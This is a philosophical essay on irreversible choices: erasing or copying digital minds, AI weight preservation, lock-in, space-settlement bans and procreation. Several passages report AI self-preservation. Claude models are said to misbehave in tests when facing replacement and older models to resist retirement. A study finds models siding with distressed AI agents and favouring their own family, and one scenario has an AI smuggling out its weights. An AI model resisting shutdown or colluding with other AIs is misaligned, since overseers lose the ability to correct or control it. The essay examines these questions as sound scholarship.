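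In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks AI development will likely produce systems that leave us uncertain whether they are people. If we treat them as people, we may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests, and if we don't, we may gravely wrong them. *The Coming Robot Rights Catastrophe* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes a case with two types of AI system, A and B, in which people disagree about which deserve rights. If we granted rights only to type A, which might seem a sensible compromise, and B was the type that deserved them, we would make both mistakes at once.

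Copying Ines increases the harm that erasure might do. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 1% chance that Ines is a person, and it makes a million copies and then erases them. The copies are either all people or all not, so the laboratory has taken a 1% chance of killing a million people, with about as much effort as erasing one file. Because nobody yet knows whether Ines is a person, the staff may not learn whether Monday's act was reversible until long after they have tried to reverse it.

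### Pausing, storing, altering and ending copying

Makers of digital minds have some half-measures that parents don't have.

| Step | What it prevents | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing | Further experiences, good or bad | Any claim the mind has to run again |
| Storing a copy | Loss of the information needed to run it | The decision whether to run it |
| Altering | Further effects of a bad design | A mind, though perhaps a different one |
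| Ending copying | Growth in numbers | Every existing copy |

None of these undoes the creation. Pausing does the least harm, because a paused mind loses only time if someone restarts it. But if the laboratory never restarts Ines, her state is hard to tell from death, like that of a coma patient whom doctors could wake but never do.

Pausing may also come too late. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones. If the staff start a mind at 1,000 times human speed on Friday evening and look in 60 hours later, it has lived through almost seven years. Stopping it on Monday morning would not undo any misery it experienced in that time.

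Storage has attracted the most practical interest. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) recommend keeping enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them, "so as not to foreclose" reviving them and giving them better lives. Ideally, developers would save the full state of each running copy when they end it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that about 0.1% of the budget might be reasonable to spend on this.

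Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, adopted a more limited policy in November 2025. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep its models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers every model it has released publicly and every model it puts to significant internal use from then on. Its stated reason is to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", so that it can make old models available again. Anthropic worried about retiring models because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, users become attached to particular models, and researchers want to study them. Most speculatively, it worried that retirement might harm the models themselves.

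Preserving a model's weights makes its retirement reversible, but not its creation. If Claude has moral status, keeping its weights doesn't restore a world in which nobody owed it anything. The policy may not preserve whoever has that status, either. *Model weight preservation*, a critique of the commitment, describes a hypothetical in which scientists use readers' DNA after they die to create happy people with the same genes. Few readers would expect to wake up as one of those people. If the being that matters is a single conversation, or a model running on a particular machine, saving one set of weights may be like freezing the ibex's cells, which gave scientists a chance to create another ibex but not to bring back the one that died.

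The critic admits that the comparison is imperfect, because weights contain most of a model's psychology and DNA doesn't contain a person's, but argues that you would still die even if a perfect double in a distant galaxy had both your genes and your psychology. That seems right about a double who arose by chance. It is less clear for a copy that someone made from you, and the critic leaves that case open. Preserving every machine that runs a model would cover more of the possibilities but cost far more. According to estimates the critic got from three AI models, storing one set of weights would cost under $100 a year, and keeping all the hardware would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much.

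Keeping the weights also preserves an option for people who shouldn't have it. In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Häggström imagines that a model already in use turns out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons. Someone might steal the stored weights, or an AI system might smuggle them out. He thinks Anthropic should then break its promise to preserve the weights, and so should not have made it. A commitment with an exception for such cases would meet his objection, though it might be less reassuring to a model with something to lose.

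Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, still offers it to paying users and lets it publish essays, which the model had said in an interview it would like to do. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number it keeps running.

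Altering a mind can correct a mistake in its design, such as a tendency to panic. A small change resembles medical treatment, but a large one might replace Ines with somebody else, which would amount to erasure. *Model weight preservation* reports conversations in which two Claude models said they would prefer modified weights to exact preservation. Developers can do both by saving the original before changing it.

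A laboratory can easily stop the copying of Ines while it has the only files. Once someone leaks them, anyone with suitable hardware can start another Ines, and the laboratory is in much the same position as people trying to stop a billion probes.

### One newcomer and 10,000 voters

New minds can also take options away from people who had no part in creating them. Imagine a town of 10,000 human voters that admits one digital resident on equal terms. She copies herself every day, and so does each copy. After two weeks there are 16,384 of her, enough to outvote the humans. If the town shares $10 million a month equally among its residents, each human's payment has by then dropped from about $1,000 to $379, and it falls below $10 by the twentieth day.

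Shulman and Bostrom use the same two cases, basic income and democracy, to argue that principles most people already accept could become ruinous for humans. Digital minds will probably need much less than humans to live on, so sharing money according to how much good it does would not help humans. The town might have to choose between a day of life for a human and a year for a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that gets far more well-being from resources than any human could. A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would have to give such beings everything.

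*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that this conflates two cases. An individual might benefit from resources more than any human does, or ordinary individuals might together have stronger claims than humans only because there are so many of them. The difference matters for a rule about large acts because a limit on copying would address the second case but not the first.

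Before the first day, the town could have limited copying by restricting only one resident's freedom to copy herself. Two weeks later, it can protect the human majority only by taking votes from thousands of people who already have them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking which limits we would accept for humans in the same position. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably make them post a bond for each child's upkeep or apply for a permit. If people could duplicate themselves, the duplicates might have to share one vote.

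Vote-sharing would remove the political reason for copying, and it passes the test of treating humans and machines alike. But it is hard on the copies, because each of the 16,384 would have a tiny fraction of a vote due to a decision that others made before she existed.

Digital minds would also have a claim to protection. Someone could imprison or torture one inside a private computer without anybody noticing, so Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to inspect any hardware that could run a digital mind. They suggest using an AI inspector that forgets everything except whether it found a crime. Even so, people would lose the option of having a computer that nobody else may look inside.

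The Center for Reducing Suffering reports that several US states have been moving to deny AI systems rights in advance. Such laws keep humans in control of votes and money, and a later legislature can repeal them. But they can't make it right to erase a mind that has moral status, and they may leave nobody entitled to object on its behalf.

AI systems might side with one another. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested how five models treated other models in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support another AI agent that expressed distress, and it showed more consideration for models of its own family than for others. The researchers can't tell whether concern for welfare caused this behaviour, but they warn that such concern could make misaligned systems more likely to cooperate, which would make any of them harder to switch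 off.

Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both do very well from a bargain that gives digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. If digital labour made the world a million times richer, the human share would be 100 times everything people have today. The bargain would be hard to maintain when one side vastly outnumbers the other. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it.

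### Designing the next generation's values

That suggestion relies on the power to choose a new being's preferences, which worries MacAskill. In his Forethought essay, he expects that most future beings will be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose those of their biological children. A dictator with this power could fill his country with people who sincerely admired him, so he would not need secret police.

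MacAskill thinks the danger exists even without a dictator. He cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may work similarly. If each generation can decide what the next one will believe, this source of change disappears even though people still die.

Suppose everyone in a society holds a mistaken moral view, and in each generation one in ten of those who would have inherited it drops it. After seven generations, only a minority still holds the view. If designers reduce the dropouts to one in a thousand, the view takes 693 generations to lose its majority, and if they pass it on perfectly, it never does. The people in this society are still free to change their laws at any time, but they no longer have the children who would have wanted to.

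Turnover can also get rid of good values, so slowing it down is not always a loss. There is also no obvious way to leave a digital mind's values alone. Shulman and Bostrom point out that programmers have to train it towards something, whereas parents can leave their child's genes to chance. They add that a "light touch" preference for respecting humans need not cause a digital mind any inner conflict. For example, its makers might design it to respect other people's basic rights but leave it free to disagree with them about nearly everything else.

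In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) want any AI that deserves the same consideration as a human to have self-respect and some freedom over its own values. Bostrom and Shulman generally accept designing a mind's motivations, but they think nobody should create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would be glad to exist. Without that limit, a manufacturer could create workers who suffer but are designed to be grateful for their existence.

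Retired Claude models already raise a milder version of this problem. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Anthropic regards training models to feel more positive about retirement as part of the solution to their misbehaviour in tests. If such training works, a model's calm is weak evidence that retirement doesn't harm it, much as Mill thought that a slave's staying put was no evidence that slavery suited him. The older models' objections are not strong evidence of harm either, since those models learned to write from humans, who fear death.

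### Proposals to hold back

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that nobody should risk a dramatic and irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons. He also argues that nobody can calculate this risk without a good theory of consciousness. People could end the ban early or extend it as they learned more. He admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first produces it.

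Metzinger thinks a being can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must also be able to have states it wants to end, and it must experience those states as simply real, with no way to step back from them. Engineers who blocked any one of these conditions would prevent suffering.

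Metzinger's conditions would not necessarily keep people from creating someone with a right to live. A contented mind that could never suffer might still have plans, friends and a claim to a vote, and erasing it might still be murder. So people could use the conditions to identify minds that are safe from misery and still not know which ones they could later erase without doing wrong.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that his case for a ban rests on a category error. It describes him as arguing that conscious machines would cause an explosion of human-like suffering, but he says only that they might cause an explosion of suffering, which could be quite unlike ours. A more practical worry is that the word "knowingly" would let a company stay within the ban by never investigating whether its systems were conscious.

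Schwitzgebel and Garza's rule is based on doubt rather than suffering. Under their "Design Policy of the Excluded Middle", as Schwitzgebel explains in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2023), developers should not create AI systems whose moral status is disputable. When everyone agrees on whether a system is a mere tool or a person, its owners know whether they may erase it. The policy would prevent cases like Ines's, in which the laboratory can't tell whether it can undo what it has done. But it allows a developer to create a billion systems that everyone agrees are people, and these would close off far more of everyone else's options than one disputed system would.

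How much the policy forbids depends on how much disagreement makes a system's status disputable. If a few respectable dissenters are enough, it may rule out most advanced AI until there is an accepted theory of consciousness. Anthropic seems to have already built a system whose status is disputable. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, a document about the model's character and conduct, in which the company says it wants neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude has moral status nor to dismiss it. Once such a system exists, whether it is right to erase it is also in dispute. Unless the system is dangerous, storing it is safer, because storage takes up only a little disk space even if the system turns out to have no moral status.

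## Can waiting or forbidding also close off options?

A ban until 2050 on research that might produce artificial consciousness, like the one Metzinger proposes, would stop people from creating minds they couldn't rightly erase. But it could also close off options for people alive now. If a dying woman hopes to have her mind copied onto a computer, and the ban delays the technique until after her death, she loses that option permanently.

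Sunstein makes a similar point about environmental rules, where irreversible losses "might well lie on all sides". A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which bring irreversible dangers of their own. The money companies spend on cutting emissions is also a sunk cost. A rule against all irreversible losses would therefore forbid both burning coal and cutting back on it. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, similarly calls the strongest form of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing" because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between.

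To resolve this, he compares the likelihood and size of the losses on each side. He argues that waiting to learn more makes sense only if people lose very little by delaying. He thinks they would lose a great deal by waiting on climate change, so the irreversible costs of cutting emissions are worth paying.

Waiting to settle space is different from forbidding it. A company that decides not to launch a probe this year can usually launch one next year, and everyone else is free to launch in the meantime. A ban removes the option from everyone it covers for as long as it lasts, and somebody has to enforce it.

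### Three galaxies a year

Waiting closes off options because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Light that leaves Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, a region containing about 20 billion galaxies. Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that this distance shrinks by about one light-year every year, so about three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable.

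| Delay before settlement begins | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
| --- | --- |
| 300 years | Less than 0.00001% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but 55 galaxies |

The first two rows follow from Ord's yearly figure, and the rest are his own estimates. Slower ships could reach far fewer galaxies, but a delay would reduce that number by roughly the same share. The estimates assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, waiting would put far fewer galaxies out of reach.

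Stars also burn while people wait, "illuminating and heating empty rooms", as Bostrom (2003) puts it in *Astronomical Waste*. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way and has about 10 trillion stars, and supposes that each star could support 10 billion people. On those assumptions, every second of delay loses the potential for more than 10 trillion human lives.

Bostrom still concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care much more about whether settlement happens than about when, because galaxies last for billions of years. He calculates that cutting the risk of extinction, or of a similarly permanent disaster, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By Ord's figures, a 10,000-year delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, or what people achieved in each galaxy, by one part in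 500,000.

The energy lost is also a small share of what remains. In 10,000 years the Sun gives off about a millionth of the light it will produce in its lifetime. Ord adds that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as starlight, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. If later generations could harness even a modest part of that, the starlight they missed would hardly matter.

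Losing these galaxies also wouldn't rule out a distinctive kind of future. Matter is spread roughly evenly on very large scales, so the galaxies that pass out of reach resemble those that remain, much as the anthem futures resembled each other. Nobody can launch an intergalactic probe yet, so no ban is responsible for the three galaxies lost this year. A ban would cause such losses only once somebody could otherwise have set out.

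If settlement waits 300 years, humanity loses a tiny fraction of the galaxies, but anyone who dies in the meantime loses the chance to see any of them. Bostrom accepts that this matters on ethical views that give weight only to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Someone with such a view should want faster progress if people alive today have a reasonable chance of living long enough to benefit, but would have to balance speed against safety. The loss to people who die waiting seems to be the best reason to think that even a short delay forecloses something important, though how much it forecloses depends on whether they really had a chance to go.

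People who wait also stand to lose more if others don't, since a rival could claim the nearby stars in the meantime. Supporters of a long reflection therefore have reason to want a ban that covers everyone.

### A pause that nobody can end

Hanson thinks such a ban could be more dangerous than what it prevents. He argues that holding back practically irreversible change everywhere for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, enough to deserve the name "world government". People would grow used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and the regime might last forever.

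How hard it is to end a ban depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose 50 governments must all agree to end one, and each independently has a 90% chance of being willing. The chance that all 50 agree is about 0.5%, even though nearly all of them are likely to want the ban to end.

Whaling is a real example on a smaller scale. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to reduce commercial catches to zero and promised to review the decision by 1990. Changing the limit takes three-quarters of the votes, and the ban was still in force when Japan left the Commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. Many people are glad the ban lasted, but it shows that scheduling a review doesn't guarantee that a ban will end. Japan was at least able to leave, whereas a ban on interstellar launches would need to stop countries from leaving, because even one that left could send out probes that nobody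 could recall.

Hanson's point about changing attitudes is harder to assess. A ban has served its purpose if people continue it because reflection has convinced them to. But if they continue it because they can no longer imagine living any other way, they are more like Clara, who could leave her teacher at any time but never will. Telling these cases apart would require asking whether good reasons for ending the ban could still persuade the people living under it.

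"Forever" may be too strong. Hanson himself says on Overcoming Bias that even a power that dominated civilisation on Earth would face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. According to Ord's table, a fifth of the galaxies reachable today would be out of reach by then.

The same post quotes MacAskill's description of a *lock-in paradox*, in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. One of his suggestions is an international rule to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. He fears that without such rules, the ideologies that produced the most military power would suppress the rest. Hanson replies that a central body able to restrain competition between nations could cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears, probably much sooner than competition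 would.

MacAskill seems right that having no rules would not keep every option open, since the strongest competitor could close them. But his Forethought essay gives Hanson some support, since he says there that worldwide institutions may last longer because they have no outside rivals to push them to change. He also thinks people who seek enough power to rule the world are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, which is a reason to worry about who would run a powerful enforcement agency.

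### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

A ban that starts as temporary can become permanent. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Each period in power gives the leaders the means to obtain a longer one, so they never need a plan for ruling forever.

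Making each period twice as long as the last is not enough to keep leaders in power indefinitely. Suppose they have a 90% chance of surviving each period. Their chance of surviving the first ten, which add up to 10,230 years, is 35%, and their chance of surviving twenty is 12%. To last indefinitely, they must also keep reducing the risk in each period, so the argument depends on whether they can. If the chance of losing power starts at 10% and halves with each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it.

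Limited controls can also expand. MacAskill warns that the world might at first commit only to some minimal moral norms, which could then lead inexorably to a much fuller lock-in. A ban on interstellar launches could expand similarly. To enforce it, governments would have to inspect factories throughout the solar system. They might then want to inspect computers that could design a probe, and later restrict groups that were likely to build one. Each step would help enforce a rule people had already accepted, though few might have agreed to all the steps at the beginning.

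### Pauses that expire

The same process can work in favour of reflection, as MacAskill argues in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025). "Viatopia" is his word for a society on course for one of the best possible futures. He would start with a pause that people might accept, rather than ask for one lasting decades or centuries. For example, the country that leads in AI could stop developing its most advanced systems for a month, and decision-makers could then extend the pause if they wanted more time. An international convention could likewise write a temporary constitution that lasted a year and then had to be renegotiated. The reflection might take months or thousands of years, but nobody would have to set its length in advance.

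One reader of the post expected opponents to see a brief pause as a slippery slope to a very long one, which might make it harder to win support for any pause. Another, Jacob Watts, noted that a constitution for a month followed by one for a year could be a gradual lock-in. That sequence does resemble MacAskill's 10, 20 and 40 years. Whether such a sequence locks people in depends on their being able to stop at each renewal if they have changed their minds.

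With an expiry date, those who want to keep a ban must get agreement, rather than those who want to end it. In the example of the 50 governments, suppose the ban lapses unless all of them vote to renew it. If each has a 90% chance of doing so, the ban will almost certainly lapse, because one refusal is enough. If a simple majority can renew it, the ban will probably last until most governments no longer want it. A majority can still be wrong, or make the next renewal easier than it should be, but a small group cannot keep the ban in place alone.

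MacAskill argues for this but gives no historical case of a pause that worked as he describes. Hanson concedes that people might be able to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times while they consider especially important decisions. He mainly objects to a wholesale ban, because many small changes can together become practically irreversible. A ban on interstellar launches alone, with an expiry date, would be much closer to what he allows.

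### Leaving the decision to worse people

All these proposals leave the final decision to someone later, who may decide badly. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes this objection in a debate about extinction. Some people argue that humanity should survive for now even if its future might be terrible, because later generations could still choose to end civilisation but nobody could bring it back. The post replies that the people in a terrible future would probably be unable or unwilling to make that choice. If they were wise, unselfish and able to cooperate, their world probably wouldn’t be so terrible.

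Suppose there is an 80% chance that careful people will control the future and a 20% chance that reckless people will. A project that looks attractive at first would, if never stopped, end in disaster 5% of the time under the careful people and 90% of the time under the reckless ones. The overall chance of disaster is 4% + 18% = 22%. If the careful people always stop in time and the reckless people never do, being able to stop reduces that chance to 18%. The option therefore prevents less than a fifth of the disasters, even though there is an 80% chance that the people in control will be willing to use it.

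This weakens the case for a ban that only delays the decision. But it doesn't justify launching now, which would deprive any careful successors of the choice without making anyone less reckless. Some group might be right that it should settle the stars before somebody worse does, but reckless groups would make the same argument. The objection better supports using the delay to make it more likely that careful people will be in charge when it ends. One of the post's readers also warned against treating the objection as a case against option value in general, since it is aimed at an argument about extinction.

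### When abstaining counts as foreclosure

Refusing to act forecloses an option if people could have used it had someone acted, but the refusal leaves them unable to use it later. Inaction always forecloses some options, so the seriousness of the loss depends on what remains and for whom. If officials keep studying a rare frog species instead of protecting it, and it dies out, no other frog can replace it. Humanity loses very little by comparison if settlement is delayed by 300 years, though people who die during the delay may lose their only chance to go.

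A ban can foreclose much more than the delay itself does, because it may leave people unable to lift it. This could happen through a veto, enforcers whom nobody can remove, or a change in values that no good reason could undo.

Suppose two treaties forbid the same interstellar launches. The first lapses after 50 years unless a majority of governments renews it, and about 150 galaxies move out of reach during each term. The second has no end date and stays in force unless all 50 governments agree to end it, so a single government could keep blocking launches long after almost everyone wants to go.

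## Can a test catch these acts without also catching having children?

Neither treaty would affect parents, because each names the launches it forbids. But a general rule against closing off options could also cover having a child, which has most of the features that made replicating probes and digital minds look dangerous. Parents can't undo it, and it creates a mind that nobody may rightly erase. It binds someone who never agreed to it, and it may begin an endless line of descendants.

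A rule that covered having children would defeat its own purpose. If everybody put off having children until the end of a long reflection, without new technology even the youngest women would be too old to have them within about 50 years. Within about 120 years, nobody would be left to reflect. A test that catches an ordinary birth is therefore flawed, and the same flaw could lead people to misjudge launches and constitutions.

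### What the child never agreed to

In a 1999 paper on lawsuits in which people seek damages for having been born, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin describes a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane as gifts for people on an island. One bar breaks an islander's arm. The gold is worth $5 million, so the islander is better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man has wronged him and owes him compensation. In her view, a rescuer may break an unconscious woman's arm to save her from something worse, but not just to make her richer.

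Parents are more like the rich man than the rescuer. A child who never existed would have suffered nothing, so creating her doesn't save her from anything, and everyone who lives will feel pain and eventually die. Shiffrin adds that people who dislike being alive can't escape it without great harm, so it's hard to presume they would have consented to being created. She thinks parents take a moral risk with somebody else's life and may owe the child more than the law now demands, but she doesn't conclude that people should stop having children.

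Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, concludes that having children is always wrong. His main argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Asymmetry Argument, compares existing with never existing. A person who exists has pains, which are bad, and pleasures, which are good. If she had never existed, Benatar thinks, the absence of her pains would be good even though nobody would enjoy it, but the absence of her pleasures would not be bad, because nobody would miss them. Harman (2009), in *Critical Study*, summarises his view as the claim that coming into existence severely harms every person. A common objection is that he treats pains and pleasures differently without enough reason, since someone who never exists can no more be relieved about the missing pains than miss the pleasures.

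Both arguments are about harm, and both could be right even if a birth removes no options. The definition of foreclosure compares a person's options with the act and without it. Without the birth, the child has no options, so the birth can't take any from her. It gives her many, along with some burdens she can't get rid of. Benatar thinks it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out, which would remove every option later people might have had.

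However, this defence of parents would also excuse acts that the test should catch. Suppose a couple could have either an ordinary child or one whom technicians had designed, as an embryo, to hold the family's religion with unshakeable certainty. The designed child would not have existed otherwise, so by the same reasoning she has lost nothing.

Parfit discusses a similar case, in which a 14-year-old girl has a baby and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so her decision wasn't worse for the one she had. Parfit also recalls a man who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and he was glad to be alive. Even if she had violated his right to a good start, he could waive that right, and the devout child would probably waive hers even more readily.

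Parfit suggests that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Applied to options, this means comparing whoever lives after an act with whoever would have lived without it. The designed child can reconsider less than the child her parents could have had instead, while an ordinary child has about as many options as any other child its parents might have had.

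The definition of foreclosure needs the same repair for whole generations because of Parfit's non-identity problem. The people who later live with a wasteful policy may not have existed without it, so a test that requires a particular person to have lost options would not count the policy as foreclosing.

### Which of us would exist without railways?

A birth also changes who will live in later centuries, but so do much smaller acts. Parfit observes that a child conceived a month earlier or later would be a different child. He thinks it plausible that, three centuries after a community chose between two large policies, nobody living there would have been born under the other policy. He asks how many of us could truly say we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

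Even small acts can change who is born. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines stopping on her way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others in turn. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child does is then partly a result of Greaves's help.

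Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes a darker story from the philosopher James Lenman. A hundred years before the birth of Jesus, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany. On a whim he spares a pregnant woman, Angie, who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) lists one possible reply, that Hitler's birth may not have been necessary for the Holocaust. But if Richard had killed Angie, almost none of the people who lived in the twentieth century would have been born, even if some other tyrant had taken Hitler's place.

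A test that covered every act that permanently changes the future would cover even helping an old lady across the road, which is Greaves's example. Such a test fails to distinguish changing which future occurs from narrowing the range of futures that could occur. Shiller illustrates the difference with a pack of cards. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of the pack and then shuffles it fairly, they may change which card comes up, but every card is as likely as before. If they remove all the diamonds, no diamond can come up, however much they shuffle.

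Shiller thinks an ordinary act is like moving one card before a deck is shuffled. It rules out many detailed futures and leaves many others open. The ones left open depend on countless coincidences, so they resemble a large random sample of the futures that were open before, and a large random sample closely resembles the population it comes from. Roughly the same share of the remaining futures should therefore contain a genocidal dictator whether Angie is rescued or Richard kills her.

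The sample does seem large enough. Shiller estimates that humanity's future could have about 10³¹ levels of overall value. A pack of cards can be ordered in about 10⁶⁷ ways, so if each order led to a different future, a single shuffle could lead to about 10³⁶ futures for every level. He measures an act's effect by its *probability shift*, which is half the total size of the changes it makes to the outcomes' probabilities. If buying one brand of cereal raised the chance of genocide in the next century from 10% to 12%, the shift would be 0.02, which would be enormous. He expects the real shift from such acts to be too small to notice.

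Another of his examples shows how an early influence can fade. One coin lands heads 98% of the time and another lands tails 98% of the time. Someone tosses one of them repeatedly, switching to the other whenever a coin lands against its bias. The hundredth toss has a 50.8% chance of landing heads if she starts with the heads coin, and a 49.2% chance if she starts with the tails coin. If each coin instead followed its bias 99.98% of the time, the hundredth toss would match the first coin's bias 98% of the time.

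An ordinary birth is like choosing the first coin when the biases are 98%. The child may have a large influence for a while, but later people and accidents will keep reversing it. A ruler whom nobody can remove makes such reversals less frequent. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but always leaves the ball in one slot.

Shiller's argument works only if some events are genuinely a matter of chance. Greaves assumes instead that exactly one future follows from each act, and on that assumption she denies that the effects fade. She also denies that the good and bad effects cancel out. Suppose helping the old lady leads to 10,000 later effects, each as large as the help itself and each equally likely to be good or bad. The numbers of good and bad effects will typically differ by about 100, so the net effect will probably far outweigh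 the original kindness.

But nobody can tell in advance which way the total will go. Greaves argues that for every story in which helping leads to a tyrant and walking on doesn't, there is an equally likely one in which walking on leads to a tyrant and helping doesn't. The unforeseeable effects therefore don't change the expected value of helping. Parfit similarly thinks that when people can't predict how an act will affect who exists, they can ignore those effects.

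Lenman objects that this relies on treating possibilities as equally likely whenever we have no reason to favour one. Greaves admits that this principle can contradict itself. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all we know is that each cover has a single colour, the principle seems to give the book a one in two chance of being red, since it either is or isn't. But if we list ten colours, the chance becomes one in ten. She still thinks the principle is much safer for cases like the old lady's than Lenman supposes.

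She is more worried about cases where people have real reasons to expect lasting effects in opposite directions and can't weigh them against each other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) replies that her distinction between these cases and the simple ones fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes. Having a child may well be one of the harder cases. One more person will probably add to carbon emissions and might also help to reduce them, so parents may be unable to say whether a birth makes the distant future better or worse. A test for foreclosure doesn't require an answer to that question. Even people who have no idea whether the result will be good can be confident that a replicator will narrow the future by occupying every nearby star.

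### Six criteria and seven acts

The table below applies six possible criteria to seven acts. The recallable probe copies itself, but any of several governments can stop every copy. Nobody can control the unrecallable replicator, and it keeps others out of the star systems it reaches. The ruler doesn't age, and nobody can remove him. The designed mind has enough copies to outvote everyone else, and none of them can change its values. A large majority can amend the constitution.

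| Act | Permanent? | Large in scale? | Spreads itself? | Affects others without their say? | Predictably narrows the future? | Leaves later people unable to respond? | Should it wait? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Having one child | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Launching a recallable probe | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No | No | No |
| Launching an unrecallable replicator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
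| A private person fixing a conviction | Yes | No | No | Hardly | No | Only herself | No |
| A ruler fixing a conviction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass-copying a mind with designed values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Founding a constitution | No | Yes | No | Yes | Somewhat | No | No |

A test based on permanence catches having a child, and it also catches the private person. It would miss a regime that was certain to end after 10,000 years, even though that end would hardly help the people living under it. A test based on scale doesn't catch having a child, but it does catch the constitution, the recallable probe and even a vaccination campaign.

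A test for self-propagation fails to catch the ruler and appears to put children in the same class as replicators. If a woman has two children, each of them has two, and so on, she could have over a billion descendants in the thirtieth generation, as many as there are probes after 30 doublings. But the population needn't have grown at all, because each descendant has many other ancestors. Shiller notes that Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places in Angie's generation. Far fewer people were alive at the time, so the same people must fill many places each. The woman's descendants may therefore only replace other people who would have been born, whereas every additional probe uses more rock.

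The criterion of affecting others without their say fails because it covers almost every public decision. People who aren't born yet can't agree to anything, so a new school or sewer affects them without their say. The criterion of predictable narrowing comes closer, but on its own it would include an ordinary election, which rules out the losing party's programme for several years.

Testing whether an act removes later people's power to respond gives the most accurate answers in the table. Outside the table, this test would also catch someone who burned the only copy of her grandmother's recipe book, since no later cook can do anything about the loss. It would restrict the private person too, unless the rule covered only other people's options.

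Constitutions vary widely in how much they restrict later change. Three-quarters of the American states must approve an amendment to the US Constitution, so the 13 states with the fewest people, which have about 4% of the population, could block one. Americans have still amended it 27 times. It originally barred any amendment that would stop the import of slaves before 1808, and it still bars any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The slavery clause was far more unjust, but it expired, while the Senate clause has no end date.

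### Putting the criteria together

A combined test does better than any one criterion. It would postpone an act that predictably and greatly narrows other people's options in a way they can't later correct. This catches the replicator, the ruler and the mass-copied mind, and it clears the other four. Having a child passes easily, because the birth doesn't predictably narrow anyone's future very much, and later people can respond to whatever the child does.

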